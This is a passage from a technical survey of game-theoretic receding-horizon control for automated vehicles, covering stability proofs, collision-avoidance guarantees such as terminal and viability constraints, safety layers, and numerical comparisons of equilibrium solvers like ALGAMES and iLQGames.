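$W$ falls far from the steady state, where the first term dominates, but the proof does not rule out a rise close to it, where $\bar{P}$ can dominate. Hall and colleagues therefore prove practical convergence, meaning that the state ends up in some neighbourhood of $x_s$ and stays there. A longer horizon shrinks $\delta$ but not $\bar{P}$, so the proved neighbourhood does not shrink to a point. Proving practical asymptotic stability, which also limits how far the state strays on the way, needs an upper bound on $W$ that they leave for future work.

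The simulation results look much better than the theorem guarantees. In a linear example with one state variable, the error would grow by half at every step without control, but two players brought the state close to the steady equilibrium. The distance left after 20 steps shrank roughly exponentially as the horizon grew. Adding a linear penalty on the final state, built from the Lagrange multiplier of the steady-state game, stopped the plans from leaving the equilibrium near their end and let the state converge fully. In a nonlinear two-player model of economic growth, a longer horizon also brought the state closer to equilibrium. Two well-behaved examples cannot show that $\bar{P}$ is an artefact of the proof, and the speed example shows that longer horizons can also do harm.

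### Filters that correct the equilibrium

Tatarenko and Bemporad's filter also leaves the players' costs alone but changes what the players do. The controller first computes the variational equilibrium $U^*(x)$. It then applies the nearest joint plan that brings the state closer to a chosen steady state $\bar{x}$ at a guaranteed rate:

$$\min_{U} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert U - U^*(x) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(x^+ - \bar{x}) \le \rho\,V(x - \bar{x}) .$$

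Here $V$ is a quadratic Lyapunov function for the motion without control, $\rho$ is a number below one chosen by the designer, and $U$ must satisfy the original constraints. If the equilibrium already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The proof is short because it requires the motion to be stable without control, as the matrix-inequality approach does. If all the players hold their steady-state inputs, the error shrinks, so at least one plan always satisfies the condition. The error then decays exponentially from any starting point.

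In the speed example, take $V = v_1^2 + v_2^2$ and require deviations to shrink to at most 95% of their size per step. When both deviations are 1, each car adds 0.225 to its speed at the equilibrium. The filter reduces this to 0.05, which lowers each car's cost from 0.101 to 0.039. But either car could lower its cost by a further 0.010 if it alone added 0.12 instead.

Tatarenko and Bemporad call this possible saving regret and bound it. Regret normally grows with the square of the correction, so small corrections give the players very little reason to deviate. But if a correction creates slack in a constraint with a positive multiplier, a player may want to use up that slack, and regret can then grow in proportion to the correction. In either case, regret goes to zero as the state approaches the target.

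Their numerical example is a randomly generated system with three players and a five-step horizon. The filter corrected the inputs in the first six steps, when the equilibrium alone would have increased $V$. The largest correction to an input fell from 0.50 to 0.03 over those steps, and the players' equilibrium needed no correction after that.

Tatarenko and Bemporad also describe a method by Dimou, Fabiani and Bemporad that adds a similar requirement to the game as a shared constraint on the players' first moves, so the players account for it when they choose their plans. Unlike the filter, this method also handles state constraints.

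### How the assumptions fit driving

The proofs cover different kinds of motion and constraint:

| Route | Motion | Constraints | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal cost | Linear | States and inputs | Convergence from a limited set of starts |
| Matrix inequality | Linear, stable without control | Inputs, convex | Convergence from any start |
| Quasi-equilibrium with end constraint | Linear | Inputs, convex | Convergence if the target is within reach of the horizon |
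| Turnpike analysis | Nonlinear | States and inputs | Convergence to a neighbourhood |
| Stability filter | Linear, stable without control | Inputs, linear | Exponential convergence from any start |

A car's position is not stable without control. If two cars travel at the same speed but 5 metres too close together, the error stays at 5 metres until someone acts, and if their speeds differ slightly, it grows. The matrix-inequality and filter results therefore do not apply directly to spacing. A local feedback controller in each car can make the motion stable first, as in the platoon. The acceleration is then $Kx + u$, where the game chooses only $u$, so a limit on acceleration becomes a constraint on the state as well as the input. Neither result covers such constraints or the minimum distance between cars. Tatarenko and Bemporad list unstable systems and state constraints as future work.

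Collision constraints are easier to handle in a platoon than elsewhere, because the order of the cars is fixed and the constraints are linear. In a merge, the cars can reach two different steady states, depending on who goes first. The turnpike analysis allows non-convex constraints but assumes that every equilibrium plan converges to the same steady state, and the terminal-cost proof assumes that the players never switch to a different solution. These guarantees are therefore most relevant after the cars have decided the order, which is the hardest part of the interaction.

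All of these proofs also assume that the solver finds the exact solution in time. *Anytime Solvers for Variational Inequalities* (2023) tests the effect of stopping the solver early in a two-player linear-quadratic game. The exact equilibrium stabilised the system. When the solver stopped early, the state ended further from the target, and the less time the solver had, the larger the remaining error.

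The costs are a more basic difficulty. A designer who controls a whole platoon can choose every car's weights, add a terminal cost to each and filter all the inputs together. If the designer controls only one car among human drivers, these changes exist only in that car's computer. The other drivers will not put less weight on keeping up with a neighbour to satisfy a matrix inequality, and they will not apply the filtered inputs.

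One designer may still have some influence. Suppose the two cars in the speed example have different ratios, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and both play the resulting equilibrium. The slowest-decaying deviation then changes by a factor of

$$\frac{0.9}{2 - \sqrt{c_1 c_2}}$$

per step, and the pair is stable if $c_1 c_2 < 1.21$. If the other driver has a ratio of 1.5, the designer can stabilise both cars by choosing a ratio below about 0.8. This works only if the other driver responds to the designer's actual cost.

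If the cars plan with different games, we can infer little about the traffic from a stability proof for either game. Suppose car 1 assumes that both ratios are 0.9, which predicts a factor of 0.82. If the other driver behaves as in the equilibrium with both ratios at 1.5, the deviations grow by about 30% per step. The error can also be harmless. A car that plans with the unstable ratio of 1.2 forms a stable pair with a driver who only lets the deviation decay.

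## Proofs about collision avoidance under repeated re-solving

Stability proofs do not rule out collisions, so collision avoidance needs proofs of its own. Papers on driving games make three different claims about it:

1. The computed plan is free of collisions at its sampled times.
2. If the planning problem has a solution now, it will still have one at the next step. Control engineers call this recursive feasibility.
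3. The cars that actually drive do not collide.

A plan that passes every collision check can still contain a collision, because a solver usually checks the distance between two cars only at the plan's time steps. Suppose two cars approach head-on at 20 m/s each, the steps are 0.2 seconds apart, and the cars' centres must stay at least 4 metres apart. The cars move 8 metres relative to each other in every step, so they can be 4 metres apart at one step and 4 metres apart at the next, having driven through each other in between. Steps of 0.1 seconds would catch this collision. In *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing*, Liniger and Lygeros (2017) plan for miniature race cars in steps of 0.16 seconds but check for collisions every 0.02 seconds.

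A plan that is free of collisions at every instant can end in a state from which a collision is unavoidable, because the constraints apply only up to the horizon. The cars can also collide even when the planning problem has a solution at every step, because that solution includes plans for the other cars that their drivers may not follow. Small tracking errors are another possible cause. In Liniger and Lygeros's simulated races, the cars sometimes passed so closely that an error of less than a millimetre could cause a collision.

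### A car that can no longer stop

A car travels at 20 m/s towards a stopped obstacle 40 metres ahead. It has no room to steer around the obstacle, and it can brake at no more than 6 m/s². To stop, it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \cdot 6} \approx 33.3 \text{ metres}.$$

The planner has a one-second horizon and only has to keep the car clear of the obstacle during that second. Coasting covers 20 metres in a second, so it satisfies the constraint until the gap falls below 20 metres. If the planner's cost function penalises braking, the car passes the 33.3-metre mark at full speed. A collision is then certain, but coasting still satisfies the constraint for another 0.67 seconds.

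The car does not have to brake until the gap is 20 metres. Even at full braking, it then hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s. The planning problem still has a solution for the first 0.23 seconds of this braking, until the gap is 15.6 metres. By then, the collision has been unavoidable for about 0.9 seconds.

A terminal constraint repairs this. If $d_N$ and $v_N$ are the gap and speed at the end of the horizon, the planner also requires

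$$d_N \ge \frac{v_N^2}{2 \cdot 6} ,$$

so every plan must end in a state from which the car can still stop. Recursive feasibility follows in three steps:

1. The car carries out the first step of its plan. The rest of the plan is still available and ends in a state from which the car can stop.
2. Add one step of full braking at the end. Full braking uses up the gap exactly as fast as it shortens the stopping distance, so the new final state also satisfies the constraint.
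3. The extended plan therefore solves the next planning problem, and the argument repeats.

At a gap of 40 metres, the planner can no longer let the car coast for the whole second. The car can still brake at a steady 3.8 m/s², which leaves it at 16.2 m/s with 21.9 metres to go, just enough to stop. It can also coast for a third of a second and then brake fully. The constraint therefore rules out only plans that make a collision unavoidable.

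A longer horizon also helps, but it has to cover nearly the whole stop, which takes 3.3 seconds from 20 m/s and 5 seconds from 30 m/s. Many driving games use shorter horizons than that.

*Neural NMPC through Signed Distance Field Encoding for Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes a robot controller with a terminal constraint of this kind. The paper derives the constraint from a policy of braking as hard as possible until the robot stops, using an approximate formula for the braking distance. The guarantee covers only the obstacles in the robot's current observation, and the paper does not extend it to noisy or changing observations.

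Stopping may not be enough to avoid a collision in moving traffic, since another car can hit one that has stopped in an intersection. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) therefore uses a stricter set of safe states. The whole car must be in a single lane with the correct direction of travel, and it must either be stopped or have enough room to stop behind the car ahead. Stopping in an intersection or in the oncoming lane does not count as safe.

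### Viability constraints in racing

The states from which the braking car can still stop form a viability kernel, meaning that from each of them some sequence of inputs satisfies the constraints forever. Liniger and Lygeros extend this idea to two race cars. Each car chooses from a finite set of paths, and its payoff is its progress along the track, or a penalty if it leaves the track or collides.

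The terminal constraint applies to both cars together. A pair of paths that ends outside the joint viability kernel receives the same penalty as a collision. In the versions of the game where both drivers try to avoid collisions, every state in the kernel has a pair of continuations that keeps both cars on the track and apart. If the race starts in the kernel, the next game always has a collision-free solution.

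In this sense the method secures feasibility despite the opponent's actions, but not against every possible opponent. The kernel contains states from which the two cars can avoid each other by cooperating. In a simpler version of the game, where only the car behind has to avoid collisions, the kernel guarantees that car a safe reply as long as the car in front drives its own best viable path. Both guarantees cover a selfish opponent, but not one that rams the other car or misjudges the game.

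Liniger and Lygeros could not compute either kernel because the joint state of the two cars has ten dimensions, five per car, which is too many for the standard grid method. They instead used a separate kernel for each car, which only ensures that the car can stay on the track. Every jointly viable state meets this condition, but so do some states from which a collision is unavoidable. The controller they simulated therefore lacks the guarantee they describe.

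Their alternative, an exact soft constraint, makes the game solvable from any state. For a pair of paths $(i, j)$, let $S_{ij}$ be the depth of the two cars' overlap, summed over the time steps. A penalty of $\sigma S_{ij}$ on each car's payoff replaces the fixed collision penalty. The constraint is "exact" because, with a large enough weight $\sigma$, neither car gains by overlapping, so the solution stays the same whenever a collision-free one exists. A sufficient weight always exists because the number of paths is finite and the payoffs are bounded. For example, if driving straight into an overlap of 0.01 metres gains a car 0.05 metres of progress, $\sigma$ must exceed 5.

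Even if every pair of paths leads to a collision, the soft game has a solution, which trades overlap against progress. Recursive feasibility therefore holds trivially and gives no information about safety. In the simulations, Liniger and Lygeros counted any overlap deeper than 1 centimetre as a collision. When no acceptable pair of paths existed, the car behind braked hard until one did.

### Margins for bounded disturbances

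The proofs so far assume that each car moves exactly as the model predicts. Patra and colleagues drop this assumption in their robust receding-horizon game of July 2026. Car $i$ moves according to

$$x_i^+ = A_i x_i + B_i u_i + w_i ,$$

where the disturbance $w_i$ can take any value in a known, bounded, convex set. It could stand for wind, a slope or imprecise brakes.

The cars solve the game for nominal states $s_i$ and inputs $v_i$, which leave out the disturbance. Each car then applies

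$$u_i = v_i + K_i (x_i - s_i) ,$$

where the second term steers it back towards its nominal path. The deviation $e_i = x_i - s_i$ follows $e_i^+ = (A_i + B_i K_i)e_i + w_i$. With a suitable $K_i$, it never leaves a bounded set, so the true path stays inside a tube around the nominal one. The planner tightens every constraint by the width of the tube, and any nominal plan that satisfies the tighter constraints is safe for the real car.

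Suppose two cars drive in line and the rear car must stay at least 10 metres behind. The correction halves each car's position error at every step, while disturbances add up to 0.2 metres. The error can never exceed

$$0.2\,(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots) = 0.4 \text{ metres}.$$

Each car can be off its nominal plan by up to 0.4 metres, so the plans must keep the cars 10.8 metres apart. To work out this separation, each car only has to broadcast its own 0.4-metre bound.

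The end of the horizon needs more care because each car adds a final step independently, by its own rule. Patra and colleagues therefore divide the spare room between the cars in advance. If the target spacing is 30 metres and the minimum is 10.8, there are 19.2 metres to spare, and each car gets half. In a frame that moves at the target speed, the rear car may end up to 9.6 metres ahead of its target position and the front car up to 9.6 metres behind its own. The cars are then at least the minimum distance apart whatever each does within its share. As in the braking example, the old plan plus one extra step solves the next problem for every permitted disturbance.

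The method covers convex limits on each car's own states and inputs, and linear shared constraints. It does not cover a minimum distance between two cars that can pass each other on either side, because that constraint is non-convex. A designer could still enlarge the forbidden circle by 0.8 metres to absorb the disturbances, but the method divides the room in advance by splitting a linear bound, and the proof that the game has a single variational equilibrium needs a convex set of feasible plans.

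The disturbances also have to be small enough to leave some room after the constraints are tightened. A driver who goes first instead of yielding deviates from the nominal plan by more than 0.4 metres. Treating that decision as a disturbance would widen the tube so much that it could leave no room to merge.

### Lines between cars, and shared rules

One way to restore convexity is to separate each pair of vehicles with a line and require both to stay on their own side, with a buffer. At each step, this gives vehicle $i$ a linear constraint of the form $a^{\top} x_i \ge b$. *Distributed Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems under Topological Constraints* (2026) combines such lines with a terminal constraint and proves recursive feasibility, but notes that stability and convergence are harder to prove for its controller. The lines also exclude some safe plans. For instance, two cars can safely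 use the same stretch of road at different times, but a line that keeps one of them off it throughout would forbid this.

*Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026) proves that vehicles never collide if they all run the same program. Each vehicle always keeps a backup plan that brings it to rest inside its own safe region, and these regions never overlap. The proof covers nonlinear motion, and the vehicles don't need to exchange plans. It assumes that the regions are separate at the start and that any two vehicles whose possible regions might overlap detect each other.

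*Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025) also uses backup plans without communication, but replaces the non-convex distance constraint with pairs of parallel lines. In *Anytime Plug-and-Play Control with Contract-Based Distributed MPC* (2026), neighbouring vehicles agree on constraints under which the rest of their old plans stay clear of each other.

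In these schemes, a vehicle is safe because the others are committed to staying out of its region, whatever their objectives, so safety does not depend on the vehicles reaching a Nash equilibrium. This suits a fleet under one operator, but human drivers have made no such commitment, so the proofs do not cover mixed traffic.

### Cars that plan for different equilibria

If each car solves the game for itself, the cars can collide even though each follows an equilibrium plan. Liniger and Lygeros show this with a front car and a rear car that can each go left or straight. The entries are the front car's progress in metres, then the rear car's:

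| | Rear car goes left | Rear car goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Front car goes left | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.83, 0.86 |
| Front car goes straight | 0.88, 0.81 | Collision |

The game has two equilibria, and in each one car goes straight and the other goes left. Each car makes more progress in the equilibrium where it goes straight. If each assumes that this equilibrium will be played, both go straight and collide. Two cars approaching each other on a narrow road have a similar problem. They can pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, but if one keeps right and the other keeps left, they swerve to the same side of the road.

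As a remedy, Liniger and Lygeros propose that the cars agree beforehand to choose the equilibrium that is best for the car in front. They prove that if the rear car can avoid the front car's preferred path, this equilibrium is also the solution in which the front car ignores the rear car. The rule thus settles the conflict by giving the front car priority. It fails if the cars disagree about which is in front, which can easily happen when they are almost side by side.

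Cars that agree on who goes first can still disagree on how much room each should make. In the ramp example, the cars needed 6 metres in total, and the merging car planned to gain 2 while the main-lane car dropped back 4. Suppose the main-lane driver dislikes slowing down more than the merging car assumes, with a cost of $4a^2$ instead of $a^2$. The driver computes the variational equilibrium with the true costs, drops back 2 metres and expects the merging car to gain 4. The merging car gains only 2, so they end up 2 metres short.

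The same can happen when both cars know the cost functions but assign different multipliers to the shared constraint. The merging car may pick a generalized Nash equilibrium in which the main-lane car makes all the room, while the main-lane car picks another in which it drops back only 2 metres. The gap is then 4 metres too short.

Re-solving the game often fixes such mismatches, because each car measures the shortfall and plans a larger correction. But the cars have less time to do this as the ramp runs out, and an equilibrium proof does not bound how long they will take to agree.

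### Inferring what the others intend

A car can also try to infer from the others' movements which equilibrium they are playing. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) began by counting the equilibria in a simulated encounter where each player crosses the others' paths. Starting from random guesses, the solver found two kinds of solution for two players and eight for three. The eight were the six possible orders of passing and two in which everyone circles the middle, clockwise or anticlockwise.

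Their method is a particle filter, which keeps a collection of hypotheses and reweights them as evidence arrives:

1. Solve the game from many random initial strategies (50 for three players), and keep each solution as a hypothesis.
2. At every step, update each solution and use it to predict where the players will be next.
3. Compare the predictions with the measured positions, and give more weight to the solutions that predicted well.
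4. Merge solutions that have become the same, and apply the robot's input from the one with the most weight.

In 100 three-player simulations, this lowered every player's costs compared with having the robot stick to a randomly chosen equilibrium. Updating a three-player solution took about 2 milliseconds. With five players and 150 hypotheses, a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average, which is too slow for traffic.

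The test favours the method, because the simulated humans played equilibria of the robot's own game. Peters and colleagues also assume that the humans have already agreed on an equilibrium among themselves. The filter cannot identify an equilibrium that none of its initial guesses led to, and it can distinguish the remaining ones only after some movement. It makes a mismatch between the robot's equilibrium and the humans' less likely but does not rule out a collision.

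*A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (2020) applies a similar idea to a robot and a person who pick up and place objects in a shared workspace. Its model of which equilibrium a person chooses includes social norms and personality. In tests with a simulated person, the robot had fewer than half as many collisions as with the best alternative. In a study with human participants, working with the robot was similar to two people working side by side. However, a pick-and-place task is much slower than traffic and leaves more time to recover from a wrong guess about the person's equilibrium.

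Uncertainty about what another driver wants calls for a different approach. Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Hypothesis Interactions in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning*, put several copies of the other car into the game, one for each hypothesis. One copy of a slow car might change lanes, for example, while another stays where it is. Only the copies have to satisfy the collision constraints. The planning car minimises

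$$J^1 + \sum_k \frac{p_k}{1 - p_k}\, J^k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of hypothesis $k$ and $J^k$ is the cost of that copy. The weight is 1 at a probability of one half and 99 at a probability of 0.99. A likely copy's inconvenience thus dominates the planning car's own cost, and the planning car keeps out of its way. At a probability of 0.01 the weight is about 0.01, and the copy has to do nearly all the avoiding.

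The method needs a feedback game, in which the planning car takes into account that cutting in would force the copy to brake. In an open-loop game, the added terms would not change the planning car's choice.

It also makes a plan dangerous precisely when an unlikely hypothesis turns out to be true. If the planner gave the slow car a 1% probability of changing lanes and it does, the plan relies on that car's driver to avoid the collision. Laine and colleagues warn that assigning responsibility to others is risky when they do not accept it. In one of their examples, the planning car was almost certain that a fast car was coming up behind and that another car would move into the same lane. It chose a middle speed as a compromise, although it should have given priority to making room for the car moving over. Laine and colleagues suggest treating the weights as levels of politeness instead of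 strict probabilities. They solve the game only once in each example, in 2 to 31 seconds, and leave repeated solving to future work.

### Safety layers for the worst case

*Approximate Solutions to a Class of Reachability Games* (Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin, 2020) explains why a game-theoretic planner needs a safety layer, a second controller that steps in when the main planner's plan becomes dangerous. In a receding-horizon game, the players' strategies match only the most recent solution, so collision avoidance is "not generally guaranteed". Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin compute feedback equilibria, so this limitation is not unique to open-loop play.

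The safety layer solves a second game in which the car's cost depends on its closest approach to anyone else during the next two seconds. An ordinary cost is summed over time, so a brief collision may hardly change it. In a simulated intersection with another car and a pedestrian, the car switched to the safety strategy when its normal plan brought it too close to either of them. It avoided a collision and kept a much larger distance than under its normal strategy. But the safety strategy is an approximate equilibrium in which the others act in their own interest, so it does not protect the car from someone who acts against their own interest.

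Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, plan for the worst case instead. Before the car drives, they compute the backward reachable set, which contains every relative state from which the other car could force a collision whatever the automated car did. In the braking example, where the obstacle is stationary, this is the set of states where the gap is shorter than the stopping distance.

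For a moving car, the set of safe states depends on what the other driver could do. Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s, and the front car can brake at 8 m/s² but the rear car at only 6 m/s². The front car can stop in 25 metres and the rear car needs 33.3, so a gap below 8.3 metres is unsafe even with instant reactions. An equilibrium in which the front driver has no reason to brake would allow a smaller gap. Keeping the larger gap protects the rear car if the front car makes an emergency stop, but in dense traffic the car may never find a large enough gap.

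Leung and colleagues' controller checks a value $V$, which is positive outside the unsafe set, 100 times per second. Near the boundary of that set, it restricts the car to inputs that would keep $V$ from falling even if the other car took its worst action. Among these it chooses the one that best follows the planned path. An older design switches to the most extreme avoidance manoeuvre, which causes heavy braking and sharp swerves. In trials with a full-scale car and a virtual car that a person drove with a joystick, the newer controller was almost as safe as the older one, as measured by $V$, and almost as smooth as a controller with no safety layer.

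The guarantee did not fully hold on the real car. $V$ became negative for a time under every controller, including the two that should have prevented it. Leung and colleagues attribute this to differences between the model and the vehicle. Their controller also allows violations of the safety constraint, with a large penalty, so that its optimization problem always has a solution, as in Liniger and Lygeros's soft version.

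The safety layer was also sometimes too cautious. In simulation, a car that stayed in its lane could make the automated car swerve, because many side-by-side positions count as unsafe if the neighbour might turn in at any moment. In some physical trials at higher speeds, the automated car left its lane completely. The computation covered only one other car, so a swerve that was safe with respect to that car could endanger someone else. Even with one other car, the computation needed a grid of about ten million points over seven state variables and took roughly 70 hours.

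A planner that avoids the forward reachable set, which contains every place another car could get to, is even more cautious. After three seconds, a car that starts at 15 m/s and may either hold its speed or brake at 8 m/s² could be anywhere from 14 to 45 metres further on. A planner that keeps clear of that whole stretch ignores its own ability to watch the other car and react, which the backward set takes into account.

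Zhang and Fisac use the difference between open-loop plans and feedback to deal with road users that the automated car cannot see yet. Until a hidden car appears, the automated car has to follow an open-loop plan because it has nothing to react to. Once the other car is in view, the automated car can respond to its every move. A plan is therefore acceptable if the automated car could still avoid a hidden car wherever one might come into view.

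Zhang and Fisac tested this in a simulated T-junction where parked trucks hid part of the oncoming traffic. A planner that avoided the full forward reachable set always froze before the junction. Their car slowed down to see more. In one run, it detected an oncoming car late in its approach and accelerated because it could safely cross first. In another, the oncoming car appeared earlier and would have been in the way, so the automated car stopped, waited and then crossed. The planner handles only one hidden road user at a time this way and avoids the full forward reachable set of any others. The guarantee assumes limits on everyone's speed and acceleration, so a hidden driver who is speeding can still cause a collision.

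## Numerical tests of solvers on driving problems

The proofs about stability and collisions assume that the controller has an exact equilibrium at every step. In a car, a solver has to find that equilibrium between measurements, often within a tenth of a second. The main families of solver differ in how they treat the other cars' plans during the search.

### Taking turns to respond

The simplest method, iterated best response, follows the definition of an equilibrium. Car 1 finds its best sequence against the others' current plans, car 2 does the same against car 1's new plan, and so on until no car changes its plan. Each turn is an ordinary planning problem for one car. Fisac and colleagues used this method for the short-range part of their planner. Le Cleac'h and colleagues object that its convergence is poorly understood and that it can take many rounds, each requiring a computationally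 demanding optimisation for every car.

Whether the method converges can depend on whether the cars update their plans all at once or in turn. In a one-step gap game with three cars, each car minimizes the square of the remaining error plus the square of its own correction. The error is 1, and the initial guess is that no car corrects it. If all three update at once, each plans to remove half the error. Any two of these plans together remove all of it, so each car then plans to do nothing, and the cycle repeats forever. If the cars update in turn, they plan to remove 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in the first round, and later rounds bring all three to the equilibrium value of 1/4.

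Shared constraints cause a different problem, which is that the solver's first guess can determine how much room each car makes. In the ramp example, if the first guess is that the merging car gains nothing, the main-lane car drops back 6 metres, and the merging car then has no reason to change its plan. If the first guess is that the merging car gains 4 metres, the main-lane car drops back 2 metres. Both results are generalized Nash equilibria, so the search stops immediately in either case.

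### Repeated linear-quadratic approximation

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' solver iLQGames turns a driving game into a series of unconstrained linear-quadratic games. It starts with a guess at each car's path, then approximates the cars' motion with a linear model and each cost with a quadratic one around those paths. It solves the coupled Riccati equations backward in time to get a feedback rule for each car. The solver then simulates the cars under these rules to get new paths, and repeats the process until the paths stop changing.

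This procedure has no direct way to handle inequality constraints, so collision avoidance has to enter the costs as a penalty. For their comparison with ALGAMES, Le Cleac'h and colleagues used $\rho/2$ times the square of the violation. With that penalty in both cars' costs, the ramp example ends up short of the required spacing by

$$\frac{6}{1 + 0.75\rho} \text{ metres},$$

which is 0.71 metres for $\rho = 10$ and 0.08 metres for $\rho = 100$. A larger weight shrinks the shortfall but never removes it. It also makes the costs much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows the solver down.

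### ALGAMES step by step

ALGAMES looks for an open-loop equilibrium and keeps the collision constraints. Its unknowns are the paths $X$ as well as the inputs $U$, with the motion model as a set of equations $D(X, U) = 0$. For each car $i$ it forms an augmented Lagrangian:

$$L^i = J^i + (\mu^i)^{\top} D + \lambda^{\top} C + \tfrac{1}{2}\, C^{\top} I_\rho\, C .$$

The multipliers $\mu^i$ on the motion model belong to car $i$ alone, while all the cars share the prices $\lambda$ on the constraints $C \le 0$. The diagonal matrix $I_\rho$ contains the penalty weights, with a zero for every inequality constraint that has slack and a price of zero. The solver then proceeds as follows:

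1. Set all multipliers to zero, and simulate the cars without any steering or acceleration to get a first guess.
2. Stack the gradients of every $L^i$ with respect to $X$ and $U^i$, together with $D$, into one vector $G$. When $G = 0$, every car's first-order condition holds and the paths obey the motion model.
3. Compute the matrix $H$ of derivatives of $G$, and solve $H\,\delta y = -G$ for a change $\delta y$ in the paths, inputs and motion multipliers. This is a Newton step. Shorten it until $G$ shrinks sufficiently, and repeat until $G$ is close to zero.
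4. Raise the price of each violated inequality constraint, using $\lambda_k \leftarrow \max(0, \lambda_k + \rho_k C_k)$.
5. Multiply the penalty weights by a fixed factor and return to step 2, until the remaining violations are within tolerance.

Le Cleac'h and colleagues started the weights at 1 and multiplied them by 10 each time in all their experiments. On the ramp, those settings give the following shortfalls from the 6 metres:

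| Penalty weight | Penalty only | Penalty with price updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.43 m | 3.43 m |
| 10 | 0.71 m | 0.40 m |
| 100 | 0.08 m | 0.005 m |

The difference comes from the multiplier updates. After three rounds, the multiplier has reached 7.99, close to its equilibrium value of 8, so the penalty term contributes almost nothing.

The Newton step takes the most computation. With $n$ state variables, $m$ inputs and $N$ time steps, it requires a number of operations proportional to $N(n+m)^3$, provided the solver exploits the many zeros in $H$. Both $n$ and $m$ grow in proportion to the number of cars $M$, so the number of operations grows as $NM^3$. This estimate is for a single Newton step and does not include how many the solver needs.

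### How ALGAMES compared with iLQGames

Le Cleac'h and colleagues ran both solvers 100 times on each of six problems with a horizon of 5 seconds. These are the mean times and standard deviations in milliseconds:

| Problem | Road users | ALGAMES | iLQGames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp merge | 2 | 38 ± 10 | 104 ± 23 |
| Ramp merge | 3 | 89 ± 14 | 197 ± 15 |
| Ramp merge | 4 | 860 ± 251 | 705 ± 209 |
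| Intersection | 2 | 50 ± 11 | 752 ± 168 |
| Intersection | 3 | 116 ± 22 | 362 ± 93 |
| Intersection | 4 | 509 ± 33 | 1905 ± 498 |

ALGAMES was faster in every case except the four-car merge. If its solve time grew with the cube of the number of cars, going from three cars to four would multiply it by about 2.4. The actual factor was 4.4 at the intersection and 9.7 in the merge, which suggests that the fourth car also made the search itself longer.

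iLQGames' solve times on the intersection problem depend partly on tuning. With two or four road users, the solver never met the limit on constraint violations at a penalty weight of 100, so Le Cleac'h and colleagues raised the weight to 1,000, which slowed convergence.

ALGAMES and iLQGames were also tested on 1,000 three-car merges, with starting positions shifted by up to 1 metre, speeds by up to 3% and headings by up to 2.5 degrees. ALGAMES solved 995 in an average of 110 milliseconds each, and 96% took less than 200 milliseconds. iLQGames solved 997 but took 350 milliseconds on average.

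The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference between iLQGames and ALGAMES comes from the algorithms, because the two solved different problems. iLQGames computed approximate feedback equilibria with penalties in place of constraints, while ALGAMES computed open-loop equilibria and enforced the constraints directly. iLQGames took longer, but it also produced feedback rules that specify how a car should respond to a disturbance before the next solve.

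In a third test, the cars re-planned continuously for 3 seconds, with a horizon of 3 seconds divided into 40 steps. Over 100 runs of the merge, ALGAMES updated the plan at 69 Hz on average. The mean update took 14 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds. Because update times cannot be negative, these figures imply that at least one update took more than a third of a second. The average rate is well above what a driving controller needs, but the rate during the slowest updates is not, since a car at 30 m/s travels over 10 metres in a third of a second.

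### One quadratic program per iteration

Zhu and Borrelli (2022), in *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach*, adapt a standard optimisation method. At the current guess, their solver linearises the constraints and replaces the first-order conditions with those of a quadratic program. It then solves that program and moves towards its solution. Each iteration needs one quadratic program, whereas iterated best response needs one optimisation per car.

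A quadratic program needs a symmetric matrix, but the matrix of the cars' second derivatives is usually not symmetric, because car 1's marginal cost may depend on car 2's input differently than car 2's marginal cost depends on car 1's input. Zhu and Borrelli therefore use the symmetric part of the matrix and set any negative eigenvalues to zero. Close to a solution, Newton's method roughly squares the error at every step. For the symmetric version, they prove only that the error shrinks by a constant factor.

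A race in which one car blocks another shows what the approximation discards. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the two cars' sideways positions. The front car has the cost $u_1^2 - \omega u_1 u_2$ and wants to be on the same side as its rival. The rear car has the cost $u_2^2 + \omega u_1 u_2$ and wants to be on the opposite side. At the equilibrium both are in the middle, and a Newton step gets there at once. The symmetric part of the matrix omits $\omega$ entirely, so each step moves the guess from $(u_1, u_2)$ to

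$$\left(\tfrac{\omega}{2} u_2,\; -\tfrac{\omega}{2} u_1\right).$$

The guess circles the equilibrium. For $\omega = 1$ its distance halves at every step, but for $\omega = 3$ it grows by half.

Zhu and Borrelli limit such steps with a merit function, a single number that measures how far the guess is from satisfying the first-order conditions and the constraints. They let this number rise for a few iterations before requiring it to fall, which helps the solver leave regions where it can make no progress. In 200 trials with a blocking car in front, the median error in the first-order conditions was about 0.0009 with these additions and about 20 with an older merit function and an ordinary line search.

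Zhu and Borrelli's solver succeeded in 99.3% of 1,000 three-car merges modelled on the ALGAMES test, with a horizon of 20 steps, and took 0.46 seconds on average. They attribute most of the gap in speed with ALGAMES to the programming language, since their solver is written in Python and ALGAMES in Julia, which is compiled.

The two methods differed more on a racetrack. Zhu and Borrelli wrote their own Python version of ALGAMES and ran both solvers on two cars entering turns of 45, 75 and 90 degrees. Each time step was 0.1 seconds. Adding up the three turns gives 600 trials per horizon:

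| Horizon | Solved by sequential quadratic programming | Solved by ALGAMES | Mean time of the first method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 600 | 598 | 0.02–0.03 s |
| 1.5 s | 595 | 584 | 0.06–0.10 s |
| 2.0 s | 587 | 536 | 0.24–0.44 s |
| 2.5 s | 526 | 450 | 0.47–0.89 s |

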